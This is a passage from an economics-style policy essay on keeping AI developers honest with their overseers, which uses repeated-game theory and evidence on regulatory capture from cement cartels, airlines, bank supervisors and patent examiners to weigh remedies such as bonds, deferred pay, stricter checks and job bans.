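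*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. According to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials, the researchers randomly assigned 481 plants to extra inspections and compared them with 479 others. The regulator had to visit each of the 481 plants once in the first quarter of the year, and each had a 66 percent chance of another visit in every later quarter. Officials could not choose which plants received the extra visits. Inspections more than doubled, but compliance improved only slightly.

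The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose. When officials chose, they inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the inspections officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

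This is a reason not to make every inspection random, even though random checks are harder for a developer to prepare for. Officials in Gujarat had poor information about pollution, but they still chose inspections better than random selection would have. An AI overseer could randomly select some of the tests it examines and choose others based on employees' tips or customers' complaints. Without such leads, its choices might be no better than random ones.

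### When the fine is small beside the developer's revenue

The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in within an hour. Suppose the two-month delay would cost this developer $100 million in profit. If hiding the runs had a 20 percent chance of being detected, and detection always led to proof, the expected fine would be $200,000, or one five-hundredth of what the developer would gain. New York's penalty escalates to $3 million for later violations, but that is still tiny compared with the gain. Even the EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover, $300 million in this case, gives an expected fine of only $60 million, assuming the AI Office can prove the concealment and would impose the maximum.

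Leverage of the kind in Harrington's model can't close such a gap if it only doubles the effect of a small fine. The violation has to trigger something that costs the developer more. Suppose a proven false statement led to compulsory inspections before each of the next four launches, and each inspection delayed the launch by a month, at a cost of $50 million. At δ = 0.9, the delays would have a present cost of about $155 million. With a 20 percent chance of discovery and proof, the expected cost would be $31 million, far more than the expected fine but well short of $100 million. That chance would have to reach about 65 percent for honesty to be more profitable than lying.

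A disclosure duty can still be useful when its fine is negligible. The developer must put its account in writing, so an employee who has seen the logs can recognise and report a false statement. If a court then rules against the developer, other overseers and customers learn of the lie and can respond in ways that harm the developer much more than the fine would. Overseers should be slower to relax their checks for a developer with a poor record that promises to do better, since such promises meant little in Short and Toffel's study.

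The legal duty to file summaries does harm if developers can easily substitute compliance for the overseer's trust. A developer that has misled a testing institute could stop cooperating with it, file the required summaries and tell its customers that it complies with the law. Legislators could prevent this by requiring more of developers that have misled an overseer, such as an independent inspection before each launch, so that losing trust leaves them worse off than keeping it.

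## What happens when the relationship nears its end or the stakes jump?

When fines are small, a developer's main reason to report the 6 runs is what it would lose at later launches. That reason weakens if the developer expects to stop needing the overseer, perhaps because a new government may close the overseer down, or because the developer hopes to get so far ahead of its rivals that nobody will dare to hold it back. It also weakens when one launch is worth so much more than usual that it outweighs the benefits of being trusted.

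### Counting back from the last launch

Suppose everyone knows that the overseer will close after ten more launches. At the tenth, the developer has no future goodwill to lose, so the overseer checks that report as strictly as it can, however honest the developer has been. Honesty at the ninth launch therefore won't make the final check more lenient, so cooperation fails there too. The same reasoning rules out cooperation at every earlier launch, as it did for the chain store. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it applies equally to a thousand launches.

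In practice, people cooperate in games with a known end. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little doubt about the other player can explain this. In the paper's game, each player earns 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Suppose that a player who defects against a cooperator earns 1.5 and the cooperator loses 1. One player thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

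With 40 rounds left, the doubtful player could cooperate until the other player defects. It would gain 40 if the other plays tit-for-tat and lose at most 1 if not, for an average gain of at least 3, whereas mutual defection would yield nothing. A selfish opponent also benefits from imitating tit-for-tat, because an unprovoked defection would reveal its selfishness, and both would then defect until the end.

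Kreps and his co-authors proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects is capped, however long the game is. With these payoffs, and leaving aside equilibria that both players could improve on, nobody defects while more than 73 rounds remain. At four launches a year, 73 rounds is about 18 years, so the guarantee is of little use for AI. The true closing phase may be much shorter, since the proof uses loose bounds. For example, if the opponent were certain to play tit-for-tat, the formula would allow defection in the last ten rounds, although it should occur only in the last one.

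Even a very slight doubt can sustain cooperation. Both players can know that neither is committed to tit-for-tat, as long as one isn't sure the other knows it. The other then pretends to be deceived because it benefits from doing so. But in all these versions each player sees what the other did. An overseer may not see that a developer left out the 6 runs, so the fear of revealing its character restrains the developer less than it does in the model.

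Benoit and Krishna's *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985) shows how to stop the unravelling even when each side knows the other's type, provided the final round has more than one equilibrium. Suppose that at the last launch the developer and the overseer can each send staff to a joint review. The review is worth 8 to each side if both take part, but a side that turns up alone wastes its time. Holding the review and not holding it are both equilibria, so the two sides can agree to hold it only if no concealment has come to light. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, the risk of losing the review deters concealment at the second-to-last launch for gains of up to about 1.5.

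In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1998) explain that a large enough threat at the end is enough to support cooperation much earlier, because the players can build further threats into the rounds in between. To keep cooperation from unravelling, an overseer with a fixed term should therefore have something it can give or withhold at the end, such as a reference that its successor will read.

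### When nobody knows the end date

Most relationships with overseers have no fixed end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from shared knowledge of the game's length can make cooperation possible. An uncertain end still reduces what the developer has to lose, in the same way that impatience does.

Let one period now be a year. Suppose being trusted is worth 10 a year to the developer, the chance of discovery *p* is 0.2, and δ is 0.95 if the relationship is sure to continue. The developer then resists gains from concealment of up to 38, by the self-enforcement condition. If there is a 30 percent risk each year that the relationship will end, δ falls to 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, and the largest gain the developer resists falls to about 4.

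| Yearly risk that the relationship ends | δ | Largest gain resisted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 38 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 18.5 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 11.8 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 1.8 |

The first few percentage points of risk lower the limit the most. A 5 percent yearly risk of the relationship ending halves the largest temptation the developer will resist, even though such a relationship lasts 20 years on average. Patient investors can't make up for a large risk. Even if they cared enough about the future that δ would be 0.99 without any risk, a 30 percent risk would bring the limit down to 4.5.

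A relationship can also unravel without any last round if the risk of ending keeps growing. In one of Benoit and Krishna's examples, two players each earn 2 per round if they cooperate and nothing if they both defect. The chance that the game continues starts near 1 and falls towards one half, so no round is certain to be the last. If cheating a cooperator earns 4, the players can cooperate throughout, as long as the chance falls slowly enough. If it earns 5, they never cooperate, even at the start, when the game is almost certain to continue. They foresee a time when the future will be worth too little to deter cheating, and they reason back from it as if it were the last round. A developer that expects to outgrow its overseer within five years could reason the same way today.

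### When one launch is worth far more than the rest

In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1984) studied how an unusually large prize affects a cartel. In their model, firms see each period's demand before they set prices. A firm that slightly undercuts the agreed price takes the whole market. If four firms share the market equally, the cheat's extra profit is three times what it would have earned at the agreed price.

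During a boom, the gain from cheating is large because demand is high now. The punishment is a later price war, whose cost depends on average future demand, which the boom doesn't affect. Above a certain level of demand, cheating would pay if the firms still charged the monopoly price, so they agree on a lower price that leaves less to gain by cheating. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for this in cement prices, which tended to fall when the economy was strong, and in price wars among American railways in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s.

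The developer's decision has the same structure. Suppose the usual gain from concealment is 5, but launching a breakthrough model two months early would bring 100. Being trusted is still worth 10 a year, which deters concealment only for gains up to 38. The developer therefore hides the 6 runs at this launch, the most important one, even though it reports honestly at every ordinary launch.

Rotemberg and Saloner assume that high demand today is unrelated to demand tomorrow. In AI, a more valuable launch may be a sign that later launches will be more valuable too. If the value of the overseer's trust grew by 2 percent a year, the developer would resist gains of up to 63. But that value may not grow with revenue. A quick review saves a developer a few weeks of work, and a developer whose sales double doesn't necessarily save twice as much.

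### What people do in the laboratory

Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), tested whether people respond to the prospect of future rounds or just to the length of the game. He had 390 students play prisoner's dilemmas for money, with a new partner for each game. In some sessions, a game lasted exactly one, two or four rounds. In others, a player rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on. With a three-in-four chance of another round, a game's expected length at the start is four rounds, the same as the fixed four-round game. The table shows how often players cooperated after three games of practice.

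| Game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Three-in-four chance of another round | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

By the last round of the games with a fixed number of rounds, people cooperated about as rarely as those who met only once. In games where another round was always possible, people cooperated three times as often in round four, but they still defected more than half the time.

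The size of the temptation also mattered. Dal Bó tested two versions of the game with slightly different payoffs, both with a one-in-two chance of continuing after each round. Both players cooperated in 19 percent of rounds in the version where theory allows steady cooperation, and in 3 percent in the version where it doesn't. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* reports that experience doesn't sustain cooperation when the future is worth too little for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Its subjects played between 23 and 77 games each, and under those conditions cooperation fell to low levels as they learned.

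People also slowly learn to cheat earlier when they know the end date. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one in which students played up to 30 games of four or eight rounds. Most learned to cooperate up to a certain round and defect from then on. If your partner plans to defect from round seven, your best reply is to defect from round six, so the breakdown tends to come earlier over time. In the eight-round game with a weak temptation to defect, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved one round earlier for every ten games played.

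The table gives results from the second half of that experiment. The second column, calculated from the payoffs, shows how confident a player must be that the partner will return cooperation for it to be better to start cooperating than to always defect.

| Game | Confidence needed | Cooperation in first round | In last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds, strong temptation | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| 4 rounds, weak temptation | 41% | 45% | 4% |
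| 8 rounds, strong temptation | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| 8 rounds, weak temptation | 19% | 88% | 3% |

Cooperating requires the same confidence in the two middle games, and first-round cooperation didn't differ significantly between them, although one game is twice as long as the other. A longer horizon seems to help mainly by making cooperation more valuable, so a stronger temptation to defect can cancel the benefit.

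When the researchers used their estimates to simulate 1,000 games, early cooperation survived only in the long game with the weak temptation, and even there it was slowly declining. *Resilient Cooperators Stabilize Long-run Cooperation In The Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a more hopeful long-run result from an experiment in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. For several days, the first defection came progressively earlier in the games, but some players kept cooperating regardless, and this stopped the decline.

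A developer goes through the end of a relationship with an overseer once or twice, not 400 times, so its managers may be slow to reason backward from a distant end and defect early. But the overseer still has to worry about the last round, when almost everyone in these experiments defected. The last launch before a developer outgrows its overseer could involve its most dangerous model.

### Companies under financial pressure

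Airlines offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and other incidents, especially among the smaller carriers. An airline that may not survive the year has less reason to protect its reputation for safety, though bad management could also cause both the losses and the accidents.

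A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates the picture. As BYU News reports in *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident was 7 percent less likely. Airlines close to their targets were therefore the most dangerous, since a small saving on safety could decide whether they met them, even if nobody consciously made that trade.

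Neither study measured honesty, and accidents are much harder to hide than test results. But the studies suggest that an overseer should watch a developer that can barely meet a launch date or revenue target, as well as one that is running out of money.

### What could shorten the horizon in AI

The most serious case would be a developer gaining a decisive lead over its rivals. A government that depended on that developer's models for its defence or its economy might hesitate to punish it, and the developer could then do without the overseer's goodwill. The belief that such a lead may come is enough to weaken honesty now, even if it is wrong. If managers see a 30 percent chance each year of gaining the lead, they will resist concealment only when the gain from it is 4 or less, and the overseer may not know that they hold this belief.

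However, a company with a lead still has offices, data centres and bank accounts that a state can reach, and the European Commission's AI Office can order it to withdraw a model. A rival may also catch up, and the developer would then need its reputation again. A lead ends the relationship only if it lasts and governments choose not to use their powers.

As AI takes over more of a developer's own research, it could bring such a lead closer. It could also make discovery less likely, because fewer employees read the logs when AI systems run the experiments. If this lowered *p* from 0.2 to 0.05, and the relationship also had a 30 percent yearly risk of ending, the developer would resist gains only up to 1. But AI systems that run experiments can also keep complete records, which an overseer with access could read. The developer still needs chips, electricity and some staff. Any of those staff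 could speak up, and California's SB 53 protects some of them if they do.

Anthropic's stock offering has made another kind of ending a practical concern. Founders and employees of a newly listed company can usually start selling their shares after about six months. Since a share price reflects expected profits far into the future, they would lose heavily from the discovery of a concealment, but only if it came to light before they sold. Suppose the chance of discovery is 20 percent within a year, and therefore about 11 percent within six months. Someone who plans to sell at six months would then favour concealment if it gained the company more than 20, instead of 38.

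Securities law has the opposite effect. In the United States, investors can sue a company over a material misstatement in its offering documents for up to three years after the offering, even if the misstatement was innocent. An offering also brings in shareholders who plan to hold their shares for decades and would be hurt by a scandal after those three years, but they can restrain the managers only if they learn what the managers know.

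Insolvency shortens a developer's time horizon more abruptly. A developer that will run out of cash unless it launches this month has little reason to care how its overseer treats it next year. Large fines also deter it less, because it can't pay more than it has left. It still has some reason to comply, though, because its models and staff are valuable, and a buyer would probably examine its safety records closely before paying for them. Several leading developers also belong to, or depend on, much richer companies that would face the consequences.

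A change of government has already disrupted oversight. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the federal government. In June, his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the renamed institute still tests models before launch. A developer that assumed after the election that the relationship was over would have been wrong, and a later government might take an interest in whatever the developer had hidden in the meantime.

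A developer with several overseers also depends less on any one election. Suppose an American and a European body's trust are each worth 5 a year to the developer, but the yearly risk of losing that trust is 30 percent for the American body and 5 percent for the European one. If both would react to a discovered lie, the developer will forgo gains of up to about 11 from lying, and more than four-fifths of that amount comes from the steadier European relationship.

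Liability that outlasts the relationship helps most. Suppose that one year after concealing something, a developer would have to pay 100 if someone had discovered and proved it, even if the overseer no longer existed. With a 20 percent chance of discovery and proof, this would raise the largest gain from concealment that the developer would turn down by 19, from 4 to 23 when the relationship has a 30 percent risk of ending each year. Former employees can supply evidence long after the overseer has gone. But such liability does little to deter a developer that expects to be bankrupt or too powerful to sue.

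### Bonds, deferred pay and stricter checks

When workers at Eastman Kodak grew worried about restructuring and a possible takeover, the company introduced a formal plan that guaranteed severance pay. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* uses the case to show how doubts about a firm's future can make its informal promises useless. An AI developer could similarly make an informal promise enforceable by posting a bond, which is money it deposits with a third party and loses if someone proves it concealed something.

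With a 30 percent yearly risk that the relationship ends, a bond of about 180 would raise the limit from 4 back to 38, assuming a one-in-five chance that the developer forfeits it a year after concealing something. If the chances of forfeiture and discovery were both one in twenty, the bond would have to be nearly 780. An honest developer with a 5 percent yearly chance of wrongly forfeiting a bond of 180 would expect to lose 9 a year, almost as much as the overseer's trust was originally worth. The overseer shouldn't keep forfeited money, because it would then profit from finding concealment where there was none.

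Making companies provide for the damage they might cause can change their behaviour, as it did in the Texas oil industry. Small drillers could take risks they couldn't pay for, because bankruptcy would limit their losses. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, according to an American Economic Association research summary. A 2001 Texas law made drillers buy insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that this requirement substantially improved small firms' environmental record. Small firms also produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

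Insurers could charge risky drillers more because they had records of past operations. They have much less evidence about frontier AI, where the worst accidents haven't happened. Bonds can also fall short, as in Texas, which bases the size of a company's bond on its number of wells. According to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*, critics expected taxpayers to pay for plugging wells that bankrupt companies had abandoned. An AI developer's bond should depend on what the developer could gain by hiding something, not on how many models it has.

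Deferred pay does for managers what a bond does for a company. A developer could hold back part of an executive's bonus for five years and cancel it if a concealment from that time came to light, even if the executive had left. A longer delay makes discovery before payment more likely. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent each year, the chance within five years is 41 percent. But executives who have hidden something have five years of pay to protect, and a strong reason to keep their staff quiet, so they should lose much less if they come forward themselves. The money would also be better held in cash than in company shares, which could fall in value when the company discloses bad news.

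An overseer can also check more closely when more is at stake. The table shows the lowest chance of discovery that would keep the developer honest if being trusted is worth 10 a year.

| Gain from concealment | No risk that the relationship ends | 30% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 50% |
| 38 | 20% | impossible |
| 100 | 53% | impossible |

In the cases marked "impossible" in the table, even certain discovery would not deter concealment, because the relationship is worth less than the gain from concealing. The overseer then needs outside penalties, or it can reduce the gain, as Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel does when it lowers its price in a boom. For example, the overseer could let the developer release a breakthrough model to a small group of customers while the checks continue. A developer that can already earn something from the model has less to gain by hiding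 the 6 runs.

The developer will usually know before the overseer that a launch is unusually valuable. Stricter checks should therefore start automatically when something measurable happens, such as a large increase in the computing power used for training, or the first use of a model to run the developer's own research. The two sides need to agree on these triggers early, because a testing institute that works by consent can get a developer to accept them while the developer still values the institute's goodwill. If the institute waits until a breakthrough model is ready to launch, the developer may refuse.

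## When does cooperation between regulator and industry become capture?

A developer that expects to deal with the same overseer at many more launches has good reason to be honest with it. But that honesty doesn't help the public if the overseer doesn't pass on bad news. Suppose the developer tells an official about the 6 runs on the day it finds them. The official leaves them out of the advice to ministers, the model launches on time, and two years later the official takes a well-paid job at the company. The developer doesn't risk losing its overseer's trust, because it never lied to its overseer.

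Capture is a lasting shift in an overseer's decisions towards the interests of those it oversees and away from the public's, so a single favour like this is misconduct rather than capture. Ayres and Braithwaite, whose pyramid of sanctions depends on cooperation, warned that the conditions in which cooperation develops also encourage capture and corruption. Under these conditions, the two sides meet often, settle matters informally, and can return favours later.

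### How a side deal holds together

In the model in Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), an owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that would hurt the worker, and can hide it but can't forge it. The worker will pay the supervisor to hide the evidence. To prevent this, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least as much to hand it over.

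Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) treats a regulatory agency as the supervisor and a legislature as the owner. A firm with low costs wants the agency to hide them from the legislature, which would otherwise allow the firm less money. One remedy is to pay the firm closer to its actual costs, which reduces what it can gain from the secret but also gives it less reason to cut costs. Laffont and Tirole also find that an interest group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance.

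No court would make a developer pay for an official's silence, so the official has to trust the developer. Work on regulatory capture usually leaves this problem out by assuming that the two can enforce their deal. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains how repeated dealings can supply that trust. In its model, the firm faces a new official in every period. If the firm hires an official who kept quiet, the next one can see that leniency is rewarded. Later officials would not see a secret bribe, and a public one would invite an investigation. A firm can defend a hire in court by pointing to the official's skills, and the two sides never have to discuss a deal.

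A simplified version of their model shows how patience strengthens the deal. Suppose a serious fault turns up before one launch in ten, and the developer gains 5 (in millions of dollars) whenever an official keeps one quiet. It could then break its promise and save *w*, the cost of the favour, but later officials would refuse to help. It keeps the promise if

*w* ≤ δ × 0.1 × (5 − *w*)/(1 − δ).

The table's middle column repeats the earlier limits on honest reporting, calculated for a relationship worth 10 per launch and a 20 percent chance of discovery.

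| δ | Largest gain from concealment the developer resists | Largest favour it can credibly promise an official |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 0.72 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 2.4 |

A more patient developer is more honest with its overseer but also better able to corrupt it. A favour worth $2.4 million could cover several years of a much higher salary. Tirole suggests outbidding such favours, but the government would then have to pay an official more than $2.4 million for every serious fault reported. If the official's silence were worth 100 to the developer instead of 5, the largest credible favour would be about $47 million, which no public agency could match.

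Reducing the stakes is more practical. If the developer could launch on time with the affected feature switched off, it might gain only 1 from the official's silence and could credibly promise the official no more than about $470,000.

In *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (1999), Martimort modelled an agency that lasts as long as the firm it regulates. Side deals between them hold only because both expect to benefit again, and they become easier as the agency ages, so regulation gets less efficient. The outcome depends on how patient the legislature, the agency and the firm are, and on what each knows. A new AI institute's good early record is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in ten years.

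### Influence without a deal

An official may favour a company without expecting anything in return. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, the companies know much more than officials do, and a few of them hold most of the resources. Policymakers who know they don't understand the technology turn to experts, many of whom work for those companies. If an official hears about the 6 runs only from engineers who think the test was artificial, the official may sincerely come to agree.

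A shared outlook can also lead to capture. James Kwak used the term "cultural capture" for the way American financial regulators, before the 2008 crisis, came to see the world as bankers did. People are more easily persuaded by those they identify with, know socially or look up to. Bans on gifts and job offers don't prevent this influence, since the official isn't hoping for a reward. An overseer can reduce it by employing its own experts and by hearing from people who disagree with the developer.

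### What would prove capture?

George Stigler began the modern debate with *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Established firms may, for example, want licensing rules that keep competitors out, so a captured regulator could look strict.

Almost any decision that helps a company can look like capture to someone who opposed it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore demand much stronger proof. A critic has to say what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence could refute. The critic must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the change and did enough to bring it about. They also distinguish cases in which the public would be better off without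 the regulation from milder ones in which industry influence makes the regulation less useful, but abolishing the regulator would make matters worse.

By this standard, an overseer that approves a launch despite the 6 runs isn't captured just because the developer is pleased. It may have judged correctly that the test was too artificial to matter. Better evidence of capture would be that the overseer had delayed less influential companies over similar results, together with messages showing that the developer had lobbied for an exception. Capture through a shared outlook is particularly hard to prove because the standard requires intent, and nobody may have planned it.

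### Bank supervisors who took turns

It's usually hard to tell whether an overseer is lenient or oversees better companies. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a 1994 American law under which state and federal supervisors take turns examining many of the same banks, every 12 or 18 months. The schedule decides which supervisor comes next, regardless of the bank's condition. After each visit, the examiners rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

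Between 1996 and 2010, federal supervisors made 62 percent of the downgrades and state supervisors 38 percent, although both applied the same rules to the same banks. State supervisors upgraded banks more often, which partly reversed the federal decisions. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital after federal visits. A bank was 40 percent more likely to end up in severe difficulty if the gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider.

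The state supervisors don't seem to have been lenient in order to get jobs in finance. If they had been, the most lenient states should have lost the most examiners to finance, but they lost fewer, perhaps because their examiners were less capable. Supervisors in states that spent more on training, or had more experienced staff, were closer to the federal standard. The local economy had the largest effect. When unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings widened by about half. State supervisors seem to have worried that a crackdown would hurt local jobs and lending.

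State regulators quoted in American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* objected that two of the four economists worked in the Federal Reserve system, which supervises some of these banks. The fixed examination schedule makes the gap between state and federal ratings hard to dismiss, but it doesn't establish which ratings were right. The gap's link with banks' later difficulties suggests that the federal ratings were often more accurate.

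An AI overseer can be too lenient even if no official wants a job at a developer. A government that hopes a developer will build data centres and create jobs may put pressure on its own testing institute, or the institute's staff may share that hope.

### What happens when officials want to change jobs

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used CVs from a professional networking site to follow the careers of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More regulators moved into the industry when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have done so if banks used jobs to reward leniency. Banks may instead have wanted people who understood the rules that regulators were enforcing.

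This "regulatory schooling", as the economists call it, creates a different temptation, which is to favour complicated rules because they make an official's knowledge worth more. Lucca and colleagues admit that their test is rather naive and can't rule out favours in individual cases.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied about a million individual applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office. Supervisors there must approve junior examiners' decisions but mostly do so without much checking. Many examiners later join the law firms that file applications, often for much higher pay. The office assigns applications almost at random within each specialist group, so an examiner can't choose easy ones from a favourite firm.

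Patent examiners granted between 12.6 and 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower figure comes from comparing each examiner's decisions about different firms, after adjusting for some firms' generally higher success rates. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in their future employer's ZIP code, where they might have hoped to work. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

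An examiner might have wanted to join a firm because they admired its work. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann used the location of each examiner's old university, which helps predict where the examiner will later work. Examiners who left for law firms had granted more patents to firms near their old university, but examiners who stayed at the patent office had not. Patents granted to future employers also received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that examiners had lowered their standards.

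These results don't prove that anyone made an explicit promise, because an examiner who hopes to move to Chicago may just avoid annoying Chicago law firms.

The bank and patent studies are compatible. The banking research compared whole states and periods, which could hide favours to particular banks. A patent examiner's name also appears on the letters a firm receives, so the firm knows who treated it favourably. If one person at a small AI institute decides whether the 6 runs matter, and the developer knows who it is, the institute will resemble the patent office. It could reduce the risk of favouritism by having two officials from different teams make such decisions and by issuing the decisions in the institute's name.

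### How AI companies influence their overseers

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 sets of policy experts in early 2024, before the United States had any general AI rules to enforce. They approached no one who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured, though many worried about the industry's influence. The experts feared weak rules, or none, more than the barriers to competition that Stigler described.

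Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, the selective release of information in nine, and the high status of technical experts and executives in seven. A congressional staffer who was interviewed compared debating technical details with AI companies to debating strategy with the military, which knows far more about its own statistics and can always produce new ones. The interviews collected opinions about influence from a small sample and did not measure the influence itself.

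Since then, legislators have passed more rules, which has given companies more to lobby about. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 249 instances of what it classifies as mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles. It also describes political groups, backed by AI investors and executives, that have pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies the industry likes. In Europe, companies helped draft the code of practice under the EU AI Act, and successive drafts weakened its protections for human rights until they became optional.

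Birhane and colleagues regard the situation as an emergency but don't claim to measure how much capture occurs. Their categories include disputed readings of copyright and privacy law, which would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard only with evidence that they had changed an overseer's decisions. Despite lobbying, the EU has gained the power to impose large fines and three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, though the laws might have been stronger without the lobbying.

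Groups outside the AI industry could also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central regulator, points out that AI threatens the economic interests of lawyers, media companies, universities and the health care industry. If these groups persuaded a regulator to block useful AI models to protect their incomes, that would also harm the public.

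Senior politicians have moved from government to AI companies. Cédric O, formerly France's minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in the French developer Mistral, and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's AI institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The government's appointments watchdog told him not to lobby ministers for them until two years after he left office. These appointments don't show that either man favoured a company while in government, but De Chiara and Schwarz's argument depends on what serving officials conclude from such appointments.

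Staff also move from developers to government. The British institute's research director, hired in 2024, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such people can spot a misleading account of a test more easily than career officials, but they may also share developers' assumptions. De Chiara and Schwarz cite a study of Brazilian health procurement, which found that officials who later joined suppliers had bought at lower prices, while those who came from suppliers bought more from their old employers, at higher prices.

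Developers can influence an institute that tests models only with their consent, even if none of its staff want to leave. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on confidential information. If access to a developer's models is worth 5 per launch to the institute and δ = 0.9, the institute would lose 45 by publishing a criticism that ends the relationship. An auditor paid by the developer, or an evaluator with other financial ties to it, may have more to lose. A legal right of access, like the AI Office's, removes much of this pressure.

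### Rotation, job bans and outside groups

Moving officials between developers gives them less time to form relationships in which favours are repaid. In a laboratory bribery game, Klaus Abbink's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004) found that bribes were significantly smaller when officials and potential bribers changed partners between rounds. But rotation doesn't stop a developer from rewarding lenient officials with jobs. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, the firm deals with a different official every time, and each official can see what happened to the previous one.

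Rotating officials also loses knowledge. An official who has worked with one developer for three years knows which engineers to call and when an answer sounds wrong. An overseer could keep that knowledge by rotating the person who signs off on a launch and leaving the technical staff in place.

Rotating whole agencies is riskier. Before the 1994 banking law, state and federal supervisors both examined these banks in each cycle. Agarwal and colleagues found that ratings became more lenient once the supervisors began to alternate, compared with similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed. Two AI overseers with different standards would probably do better to examine an important launch together than to take turns.

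Job restrictions directly address capture through regulators' career prospects. Sheila Bair, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they regulated, PBS reported. Such a ban could make it harder to recruit. Of the people who joined American bank regulators in 1988, 88 percent stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who joined two decades later. The best educated tended to leave soonest. AI institutes compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world, and a good researcher might refuse a government job that ruled out returning to those companies.

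A temporary ban, or cooling-off period, has smaller drawbacks but also deters less. At a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a two-year wait reduces the present value of a promised job by only 19 percent. An honest official could lose much more, because technical knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly and a developer that wants it may not wait. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their patent results alone don't justify such restrictions, since the prospect of a better job may also attract talented officials and make them work harder.

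De Chiara and Schwarz suggest making the ban on joining a developer depend on what the official reported. An official who reported a serious fault could join immediately, since the job could hardly be a reward for silence, while one who reported nothing would have to wait. In their model, this usually works better than banning everyone. It would be awkward in AI because honest inspections may often find no serious fault, so many honest officials would have to wait. Officials might also exaggerate faults to avoid the wait, which the basic model rules out by assuming that they can't fabricate evidence. De Chiara and Schwarz add that a firm able to influence safety might invest less in it so that more officials have faults to report and the firm can hire them.

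Ayres and Braithwaite's main answer to capture is tripartism, which gives a public-interest group a role in regulation. The group would see all the regulator's information, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same power to sue or prosecute. A side deal would then have to satisfy the group as well. In the earlier example, a developer with δ = 0.9 could credibly promise favours worth up to 2.4. If the official and the group each wanted 1.5 to keep quiet, the developer would need to promise 3, and the deal would fail.

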